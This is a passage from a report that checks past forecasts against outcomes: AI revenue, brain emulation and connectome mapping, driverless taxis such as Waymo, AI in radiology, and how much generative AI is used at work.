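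The AI Digest respondents made the opposite error, forecasting about half the actual revenue for the end of 2025. The *AI 2027* forecast fell between the two and was the closest for that date. Revenue grew faster than most informed people expected but not clearly faster than the boldest forecast, so these results don't suggest that everyone underestimates it.

The prediction graded wrong was that open models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind. That gap supports the grade because the essay's advice about guarding secrets depends on rivals being unable to catch up within months. Some readers still thought the grade too harsh because the best models were proprietary.

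Neither an American government AI project nor a full-scale Chinese mobilisation had appeared by mid-2026. Aschenbrenner expects the American project in 2027 or 2028, so that forecast could still come true. *AI 2027* predicted that China would mobilise by mid-2026, which was too early. Governments, like the public, may react more slowly than people who follow AI closely expect.

His forecast that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 was still unresolved at the second anniversary. The grader saw AI that programmed well, but no system that carried out research on its own from start to finish. METR's findings make the forecast more plausible than it looked then, but they concern AI that makes human researchers much faster. A company could get a large speed-up and still need people for the parts its models do badly.

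## Brain science: simulating, mapping and explaining the brain

Both of those scenarios assumed that human-level AI would come from larger and better versions of existing models. Around the turn of the century, some forecasters expected it to come from neuroscience instead. They thought researchers would either copy a brain into a computer, or work out how brains think and write software on the same principles. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that copying a brain was easier to forecast than AI, because researchers could compare existing microscopes and computers with what copying would require, but had no clear measure of how far away AI was.

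Progress in brain science can mean measuring the brain, by recording its neurons' activity or mapping the connections between them; simulating it, with a computer model that behaves as the brain does; or explaining why those neurons and connections produce sight, memory or thought. The best-known forecasts of simulation and explanation came from a few enthusiasts, who predicted dates that were much too early. Mapping has gone better, but hardly anyone published dates for it.

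Neuroscientists also distinguish a simulation, which only has to match what the brain does, from an *emulation*, which has to do it through the same internal mechanisms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

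Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulating a brain would require a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects the ones it touches, but not an explanation of how the brain works. If they were right, explanation could lag decades behind without delaying emulation.

### A human brain within ten years

On July 22, 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. Ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) noted that he had not done it.

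By then Markram had made a similar forecast with a later deadline. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which he founded and at first directed. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said the project would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. It ended in 2023 without doing so. It received only €607 million of the €1 billion its backers had promised, but money was probably not the main obstacle. Other groups have since used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with very simplified neurons, but they lack the data to make such a model resemble a real brain.

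The project's written goal was much more modest than Markram's forecast. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* describes a 2012 proposal by its members to "lay the technical foundations" for computer-based brain research. The project did much of that. Its brain atlas grew from 40 or 50 mapped areas to more than 200, according to IEEE EMBS's *Mapping the Impossible*, and its online research platform, EBRAINS, attracted around 10,000 subscribers. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a strongly positive assessment by a panel of scientists for the European Commission. EBRAINS has an obvious interest in publicising that verdict, and a goal of laying foundations is much easier to meet than a forecast as clear as Markram's, which failed.

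His forecast was not the field's forecast either. Scientific American reports that his claims met widespread scepticism from other neuroscientists when the project began.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, which made it the obvious first animal to emulate. In 2011 David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, was working on a project called Nemaload, in which he planned to use optogenetics, a way of controlling neurons with light, to disturb a living worm's nervous system thousands of times and record how it responded.

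Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. He also wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). He abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025, at least eleven years past his original estimate.

He had warned readers that, as a disciple of Kurzweil, he tended to give ridiculously early dates for breakthroughs. One reader correctly predicted, with 90% confidence, that nobody would have emulated the worm by 2015. The reader used no neuroscience, reasoning instead that new PhD students are usually far too optimistic and end up with something quite different from what they planned.

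OpenWorm, a volunteer project that also began around 2011, has built a model worm that can crawl. Signals in the model run from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated neurons don't respond to what the body senses. According to Asterisk, OpenWorm made little progress in its first decade towards a scientific simulation of the worm's brain, because the data it needed didn't exist.

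The 1986 map was not enough, partly because it combined tissue from five worms and recorded which neurons connect but not how each one behaves electrically. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no direct connection with. Recording the whole nervous system at once would help, but nobody has managed it. In one of the larger studies, researchers recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each and captured roughly 150 neurons in the head, about half of the worm's neurons.

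Recent models are better. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, combines simple senses with a body and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards a target. Another group trained neural networks, which had no body or sensory input, on recordings from 284 worms. The best of these networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds.

How over-optimistic the forecasts were depends on what counts as success. Researchers had simulated how the worm controls its movements in 2005, so a crawling model would have been an easy target in 2011. An emulation that behaves like a real worm, and does so for the same reasons, still seems far off.

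The worm's history doesn't refute Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that emulating a brain doesn't require an overall explanation of how it works, because nobody has yet assembled the list of parts and rules they called for. In 2008 they noted that the electrical properties of the worm's neurons were still unknown, probably because such small cells are hard to study. They also thought computers were already powerful enough to simulate many invertebrate brains, so they didn't expect a lack of computing power to delay the worm's emulation.

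### Brain maps

Researchers make most brain maps by cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. For the 1986 worm map, people traced the neurons with coloured pens, and the project took about 15 years. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The table shows how the maps have grown.

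| Published | What it covers | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | About 5,000 |
| 2020 | Fruit fly, half of a female's central brain | 25,000 | 21 million |
| 2024 | Fruit fly, whole female brain | About 139,000 | Over 50 million |
| 2025 | Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| 2026 | Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 125 million |
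| 2026 (draft) | Young zebrafish, whole brain | About 140,000 | Proofreading unfinished |

The male fly map is the largest by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). The fish map is smaller but may be more useful for emulation. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the team recorded the living fish's neural activity during several behaviours before mapping its brain, so researchers can compare each neuron's connections with its activity.

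Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was too pessimistic about brain mapping, the opposite of Markram's error. In a famous 1979 remark, he called it impossible to obtain an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Forty-six years later, when the mouse map came out, Princeton University (2025) announced that exactly such a diagram was complete. The announcement slightly overstated the result, because researchers had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Crick gave no date, so the size of his error can't be scored.

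Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron has also fallen, from about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent fish projects. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that better AI had brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the charity's proofreading estimate was more than twenty times too high. Nobody has yet tried to map a whole mouse brain, and current projects aim for 2–3% of one.

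Recording living brains has improved more slowly than mapping dead ones. The best methods now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008, and researchers can monitor around a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, about 1% of the neurons in its brain. Physical limits may make it impossible to record the whole brain neuron by neuron.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom listed milestones on the way to a human emulation but put no dates on them. We can therefore use their list to measure progress, but not to tell whether the field is ahead of or behind forecast.

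| Milestone | What it requires | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Organism simulation | A model of a whole animal and its surroundings, based on general data about the species | Partly reached, with the worm |
| Complete inventory | Every connection in a nervous system, plus the electrical properties of its cells | Not reached |
| Automated pipeline | Software that turns a tissue sample into a working model with little human help | Not reached |
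| Worm or insect emulation | A copy of one individual animal's nervous system | Not reached |
| Mammal emulation | The same for a mouse, then a larger mammal, then a human | Not reached |

Fly research has come closest to the insect milestone. A model of the fly's whole brain, based on its wiring diagram, correctly predicted how some circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But the model represents instinct, not anything a particular fly has learned. The roadmap suggested training an animal before scanning it, to check that the emulation preserves what the animal learned. The automated pipeline is also some way off, since Janelia expects proofreading the fish map to take about 35 person-years.

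The roadmap did give dates for the computer hardware. It estimated that simulating every neuron in a human brain with a fairly simple model would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. It projected that $1 million would buy that much computing power in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. In 2023, $1 million would have bought enough of Nvidia's best consumer graphics cards for about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The faster trend implied about 240 times more than that by 2023, and the slower trend about 50 times less. The outcome was near the middle of the range on a log scale, but the range was so wide that this shows little forecasting skill.

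### Kurzweil's dates and Koch's bet

Ray Kurzweil expected scientists to explain the brain well enough to build AI from the explanation. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that by 2029 they would have worked out the methods used by many, but fewer than half, of the brain's specialised regions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he made the bolder forecast that there would be effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, with brain research as a main source of the methods.

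Software that can hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems did arrive in the mid-2020s. Its developers built it mainly by training large neural networks on text, without first finding out how the brain does these things. (The networks descend from an early, crude model of neurons.) Kurzweil's date for capable software therefore looks much better than his explanation of how it would be developed. Anyone who agreed with him that understanding the brain was a necessary step, but doubted that neuroscience would move so fast, would have expected such software much too late.

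Volunteers have graded Kurzweil's wider record twice. They found that the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book were about evenly divided between right and wrong. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) covers the same book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four people made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements, and they rated more than half of the statements strongly wrong. Most of the book's predictions were that some technology would exist or be common by a certain year, so a wrong one is usually an over-forecast. A prediction for 2019 that came true in 2022 would still count as wrong.

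Kurzweil's predictions are hard to grade, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the first grading, observed that only a charitable reader will accept a vague prediction as more or less true. The commenter added that misunderstandings tend to count against the forecaster, because most random statements about the future turn out false. Neither overall grade is much evidence about his brain forecasts, because they are only a small part of each list.

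The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a better-defined forecast. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine (New Scientist, 2018) that within 25 years researchers would find a "clear" pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness (Scientific American, *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*). Such a finding would have been only a partial explanation, because it would not show why there is any conscious experience at all.

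Koch recalls in WYSO's *A 25 year-old bet on human consciousness gets settled* (2023) that he conceded on stage in New York in 2023 and handed over six bottles. By then researchers had plenty of candidate patterns but did not agree on one. One bet is very weak evidence of bias, especially with an expert on each side. A second bet between them runs until 2048, and the science writer John Horgan, whom Murphy quotes in *Consciousness*, expects Koch to lose that one too.

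Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain stores memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom specialise in the physical basis of memory. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections, but there was no consensus on which features of a connection hold the information. Respondents were also split on whether a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure would in principle be enough to read out a specific memory, with 46% agreeing and 32% disagreeing. In genetics, which the paper uses as a comparison, biologists know exactly which DNA sequences code for which parts of a protein, but nobody knows the equivalent for memory.

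### Whether mapping beat explanation

Progress in mapping the brain has probably matched expectations more closely than progress in explaining it, but the evidence is thin. Crick's remark and the charity's cost estimate were too pessimistic about mapping, and Kurzweil and Koch were too optimistic about explanation. But these are mostly forecasts that people happen to remember, and a set of dated forecasts from 2008 would be a much fairer test.

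There is at least a good reason to expect forecasts of mapping and explanation to differ. A map twice as large needs about twice as many images and twice as much tracing, so forecasters can extend trends in speed and cost. Explanation has no comparable unit of work. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, but by the time researchers know which projects theirs resembles, they have done much of the work. This is a reason to expect forecasts of explanation to vary widely, but not, on its own, to expect them to be too early.

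AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics about eleven years before the date implied by the LEAP panel's forecasts, so understanding doesn't always arrive later than experts expect. A mathematician can check a proof without collecting data, but researchers may have to wait years for the recordings needed to test a theory of memory. The brain forecasts may therefore have failed because measurements were missing, rather than because explanation is always slow. Evidence from one field is only enough to suggest this, and some people would say that a proof is different from an explanation.

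### When neuroscientists expect an emulation

Neuroscientists as a group are much more cautious than Markram or Dalrymple were. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
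| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 50% date for the worm is 25 years after the date by which Dalrymple would have been extremely surprised if the problem were still unsolved. The definition was strict, as the emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the original animal. Respondents chose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so the dates for human emulation are rough. Only about 7% of the larger group surveyed and 12% of the memory specialists responded. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so emulation enthusiasts are less likely to have been over-represented.

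This was the first formal survey of its kind, so there are no older answers to check for bias. A few forecasters made bold predictions that failed, but most neuroscientists never shared those predictions, so the failures are not a reason to push these dates later.

Other forecasts for a human emulation are earlier. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought one should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough. In 2014, Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures, with random values for the computing power needed, the budget, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. Of the futures in which an emulation arrived, half had one by 2064 and a quarter by 2053. He said the results largely combined his own guesses and advised treating them with great caution. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, which employs one of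 the 2025 report's authors, also suggests a wait of a few decades.

Sandberg's model and the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues differ on what will cause the delay. Computing power was the last requirement met in 56% of the model's futures in which emulation succeeded, and scanning in only 8%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience was most often last, at 51%. Zanichelli and colleagues consider data a more fundamental limit than hardware. If they are right, cheaper chips alone will not bring an emulation much closer.

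AI is the best reason to think the survey's dates are too late. Respondents answered between August and October 2024, before AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem or clearly sped up AI research. Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience, and AI has since made tracing neurons far cheaper. But researchers can't yet use AI to avoid recording living brains, and a map of a human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, about two thousand times as much as a map of a mouse brain. Recent AI progress is therefore a better reason to expect a complete mouse map early than to expect a human emulation long before 2125. Google's researchers, who helped map the fly brain, still describe modelling the whole human brain as out of reach.

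## Deployment and adoption: driverless cars, radiologists and use at work

Driverless taxis, software that reads X-rays, and chatbots already exist, so there is a record of how fast people adopt them, unlike brain emulation, which nobody has yet achieved even for a worm. A forecast about any of the three can be wrong about when the technology first works, when regulators allow it, or when it becomes widespread. Many forecasters gave a single date without saying which of these they meant.

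For driverless taxis, demonstration, public launch and widespread use are years apart. In 2015 a Google car with nobody at the wheel carried a blind man through Austin, Texas. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. In late 2026 Waymo still provides less than 1% of American ride-hailing trips.

### What companies and analysts forecast

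The table compares some well-known company forecasts with what happened. If a forecast is still unmet, the slip will keep growing.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin (2012): ordinary people able to ride within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened its service near Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Ford (2016): cars with no steering wheel in a commercial taxi service | 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 | 5 years so far |
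| General Motors (2017): large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its Cruise unit began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, on a small scale | At least 2.5 years |
| Waymo (2018): enough cars for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 70,000 trips a day in late 2026 | 4 years so far |
| Tesla's Elon Musk (2019): over a million robotaxis | 2020 | A few dozen cars in Austin in late 2025, with an employee aboard | At least 5 years |

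All five forecasts were too high. Brin forecast only that people would be able to try the cars, and he was off by three years. Waymo and Musk forecast huge fleets, and neither is close to having one. Waymo's trips in late 2026 are about a fourteenth of the number it planned for, a log error of −3.8.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list of twenty forecasts that major executives made around 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen had reached their deadlines and none had come true, even late. Brooks uses the list to show how strong the hype was, so it isn't a fair sample of what the industry expected. His standard is also strict, since he doesn't count a service as driverless if remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, as they do at Waymo.

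Independent analysts made some of the largest errors. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported research suggesting that shared, self-driving electric cars could account for a quarter of all miles driven in the United States by 2030. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, but by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven a total of about 270 million miles without a driver.

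A month later the think tank RethinkX went further. According to Electric Cars Report (2017), it expected the number of passenger vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, with shared self-driving cars making up 60% of the total. That would be about 26 million. Goldman Sachs now forecasts about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030. If Goldman is right, RethinkX's forecast will be about 750 times too high, a log error of −9.6.

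### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older versions drove many of the miles behind these figures.

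California regulators nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on November 5, and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

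California's freeway service had begun only a year earlier, and Waymo had already suspended it once, from May until late July. So "allowed" does not always have a single date, because regulators can withdraw permission, or extend it in one place while restricting it in another. In August, California had approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the company's filings with the state. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year before. But rides had fallen in July and August, when freeway service was suspended or only partly restored, and there were 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. Nearly 48% of the miles its cars drove that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41%. Waymo may have been adding cars faster than customers, or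 positioning them for the expansion.

No agency publishes the driverless share of ride-hailing trips, but we can estimate it in two ways. For its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute put the share at 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, when Waymo gave roughly 150,000 rides a week. If the market hasn't grown since, Waymo's half a million rides a week would be about 0.9% of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes a panelist whose arithmetic implies a larger market of about 14 million trips a day, which would make Waymo's share 0.5%. Waymo's smaller rivals would add a little to either figure.

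### Brooks's predictions and other sceptical forecasts

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions with dates, which he has reviewed every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers at the time thought he was very pessimistic.

| Event | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 |
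| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo would have to roughly quadruple its areas by the end of 2027 to beat this date |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |
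| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 |

Brooks's clearest miss was his forecast for driverless taxis that pick people up where they want, which arrived about eight years before his earliest date. He qualifies this by noting that Waymo's cars still choose where to stop, often not quite at his door, and call on remote staff when they get stuck. He wrote that people believed these calls happened every few miles. Hubbard's figures show about 162,000 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The definitions may differ, because a car might ask for advice without stopping, but the service looks closer to what Brooks had in mind than he acknowledged.

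Brooks's forecasts of how fast the taxis would spread have done better, partly because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given. If driverless taxis never reach 50 cities, his 2028 prediction will still be correct. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have very few misses for decades, but the predictions would be useless for planning a business. Brooks's record therefore shows that he seldom expected things too late, but not whether he is unbiased.

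He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales "no earlier than 2027". They will almost certainly not reach that share in 2027, so the prediction will hold as worded, yet he calls it much too optimistic. (The 10.5% figure was unusually high because buyers were hurrying to claim a tax credit before it expired.) Enthusiasts called him a pessimist, but he thinks his predictions overall were a little too optimistic.

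Other sceptics declared victory too early. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That was reasonable for Cruise, which had suspended its cars after one dragged an injured pedestrian, and which General Motors closed in December 2024. But it did not describe the industry well, since Waymo's weekly rides more than tripled over the following two years. Even in January 2026, Brooks said only that Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year, although by then he respected its record of keeping its promises.

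S&P Global Mobility made a more careful sceptical forecast, that driverless technology would not be widespread for another decade. Waymo's growth does not contradict this forecast, because a service can be popular in San Francisco but rare nationally.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was forecasting how accurately software would read medical images and, by implication, how many radiologists hospitals would need.

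The forecast about the test soon began to come true, at least for narrow tasks. In 2017 Stanford researchers published CheXNet, a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays slightly better than the average of four radiologists. A later Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women is stronger evidence because it took place in ordinary breast-cancer screening. Software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them instead of the usual two. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show that software alone is better.

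General-purpose models took longer. In September 2025 researchers published a test of 50 difficult cases, in which experienced radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the best chatbot diagnosed 30%. About two months later a newer model reached 51%, ahead of the trainee radiologists in the original study. Models have improved a great deal since, so the remaining gap may now be small. Hinton's five-year forecast was too short for software to beat radiologists on all kinds of cases, but his ten-year figure may prove nearly right.

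Regulators have not been the main obstacle either. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36% over the same decade, so the real increase was about 9%. Rising pay and unfilled vacancies suggest that radiologists were not becoming unnecessary.

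AI can get much better at reading images and leave the number of radiologists' jobs almost unchanged, because reading images is only part of the work. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also plan and supervise scans, teach, and talk to patients and other doctors. If software halved the reading time, a hospital would need 18% fewer hours of radiologists' work for the same number of patients. If the number of patients who need scans then grew by 3% a year, the hospital would be back to its original staffing in about seven years. Cheaper and faster scans might also lead doctors to order more of them.

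Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. If his forecast is limited to image analysis, it was off by a few years. But he had given his audience career advice, and someone who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade of strong demand. His forecast is also only one famous remark, and no survey from 2016 shows whether other AI researchers, or radiologists, would have agreed with him.

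### AI-assisted hours at work

Chatbot use at work is a better test of forecasts, because experts made numerical predictions and a regular survey measures the outcome. The LEAP panel forecast the share of all American working hours in which people use generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). The median expert expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

The outcomes come from a quarterly national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which asks workers how much they use these tools. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the share of hours as 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share grew steadily between those dates, it was about 5.5% at the end of 2025, so the 4% forecast was too low, with a log error of about +0.5.

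However, the panelists had started from the wrong number. The institute showed them a baseline of 2% for September 2024, from an early version of the economists' paper, and a later version roughly doubled it. Separating the two parts of the error gives a surprising result:

| Part of the error | Assumed | Actual | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share, late 2024 | 2% | 4.1% | +1.0 |
| Growth to the end of 2025 | 2 times | 1.3 times | −0.6 |
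| Share at the end of 2025 | 4% | About 5.5% | +0.5 |

The experts expected the share to double in a little over a year, but it rose by about a third. They overestimated the growth, even though their forecast of the level was too low. In the AI Digest revenue forecast, by contrast, an outdated baseline and an underestimate of growth both made the estimate lower. If the institute had given the panel a baseline of 4.1% and the experts had still expected the share to double, they would have forecast 8.2%, about 50% above the true figure. This correction is rough, because they might have predicted less growth from a higher baseline.

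AI-assisted work hours are hard to count. One LEAP panelist asked how to count a brief that used to take five hours and takes 30 minutes with AI. If it counts as 30 minutes, assisted hours could fall as the software becomes more useful. The survey also asks workers how much time AI saves them, and the reported savings rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all working hours. Both measures depend on workers' own estimates.

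Many people use AI at work, but most do not use it for many tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. At least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations, and fewer than 3% of job tasks reach that level of use. Estimates of adoption also depend heavily on what is measured. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms said they used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The last figure is much higher than the first partly because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people.

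### ChatGPT and earlier technologies

People could try ChatGPT free on a phone or computer they already had, and it needed no permit. It had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022, by a widely quoted estimate. Hardly anyone had published a dated forecast of how many people would use such a product, so we can't score forecasts of its uptake as we can for driverless cars. The next best check is to compare its uptake with that of earlier technologies.

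Bick, Blandin and Deming found that Americans adopted generative AI faster overall than they had adopted personal computers or the internet, but at work they adopted it only about as fast as the personal computer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also concludes that generative AI reached mass adoption faster than either earlier technology, and puts its adoption at nearly 53%.

Generative AI use has grown faster outside work than at work. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the share of American adults under 65 who used it outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7% in the year to August 2025, while the share who used it for work rose from 33.3% to 37.4%.

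Consumer software is an exception to the pattern of late adoption, if adoption includes people who have only tried it or use it occasionally. The comparison with personal computers slightly favors ChatGPT, because early computers cost thousands of dollars and ChatGPT runs on devices people already own. For the same reason, similar products can be expected to spread quickly. An office worker can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, while Waymo needs a regulator's approval, a depot and a fleet before it can offer rides in a new city.

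The exception is weaker at work, where employees adopted generative AI at an ordinary pace for a major office technology. The experts who forecast the number of work hours assisted by generative AI expected faster growth than occurred. A forecast that offices would adopt it as quickly as ChatGPT gained users would also have been too high.

### Forecasts for 2030

LEAP has forecasts for both driverless rides and AI-assisted work in 2030.

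| Share in the United States | Latest estimate | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.5–0.9% (late 2026) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% (mid-2026) | 18% | Similar to experts | 10% |

The driverless forecasts for 2027 already look too high. The median expert expected driverless cars to make 7% of ride-hailing trips that year, which would require their share to grow at least eightfold in about twelve months. Superforecasters expected 2%, which would still require it to more than double. One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had doubled the 2024 baseline every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He warned that a single year without growth would change his forecast dramatically. His method puts the current share at about 1.1%, but the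 actual share is probably lower.

Waymo's weekly rides have grown about 1.8-fold a year since late 2024. Four more years at that pace would bring the driverless share to between 6% and 10%. The superforecasters' 8% is in the middle of that range and matches Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2030. If growth slows to the 50% a year that Waymo achieved in California, the share would be only 3% to 5%. To reach the experts' 20%, the share would have to more than double every year, so a new competitor would probably have to expand very fast. Tesla is the usual candidate, but its forecasts have a poor record.

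Industry experts are still pushing back the dates by which they expect driverless vehicles. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of people who work on autonomous vehicles, found that most expected dates had slipped by one to two years since 2023. Respondents now expect large-scale robotaxi service around the world in 2030 instead of 2029, and viable driverless trucks in 2032 instead of 2031. Goldman Sachs has also lowered its forecast for a less ambitious technology. It now expects cars that let the driver look away from the road in some conditions to make up 10% of global sales in 2030, down from about 12%. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, which is far more modest than what analysts forecast in 2017.

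The forecast for AI-assisted work needs less adjustment. The AI-assisted share of work hours will reach about 13% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 23% if it keeps growing by the same proportion. The experts forecast 18%, midway between the two, so they may be about right, although they assumed a baseline that was too low and growth that was too fast. The public's forecast of 10% would require growth to slow markedly.

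## Practical help: software developers and laboratory novices

Surveys of AI use at work depend on workers' own estimates of how much time it saves them. Researchers can check these estimates with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. Experts forecast the results of two trials from 2025 before seeing them. In one, experienced software developers worked on their own projects, and in the other, novices attempted laboratory biology. In both, the experts expected AI to help much more than it did.

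### Experienced developers in early 2025

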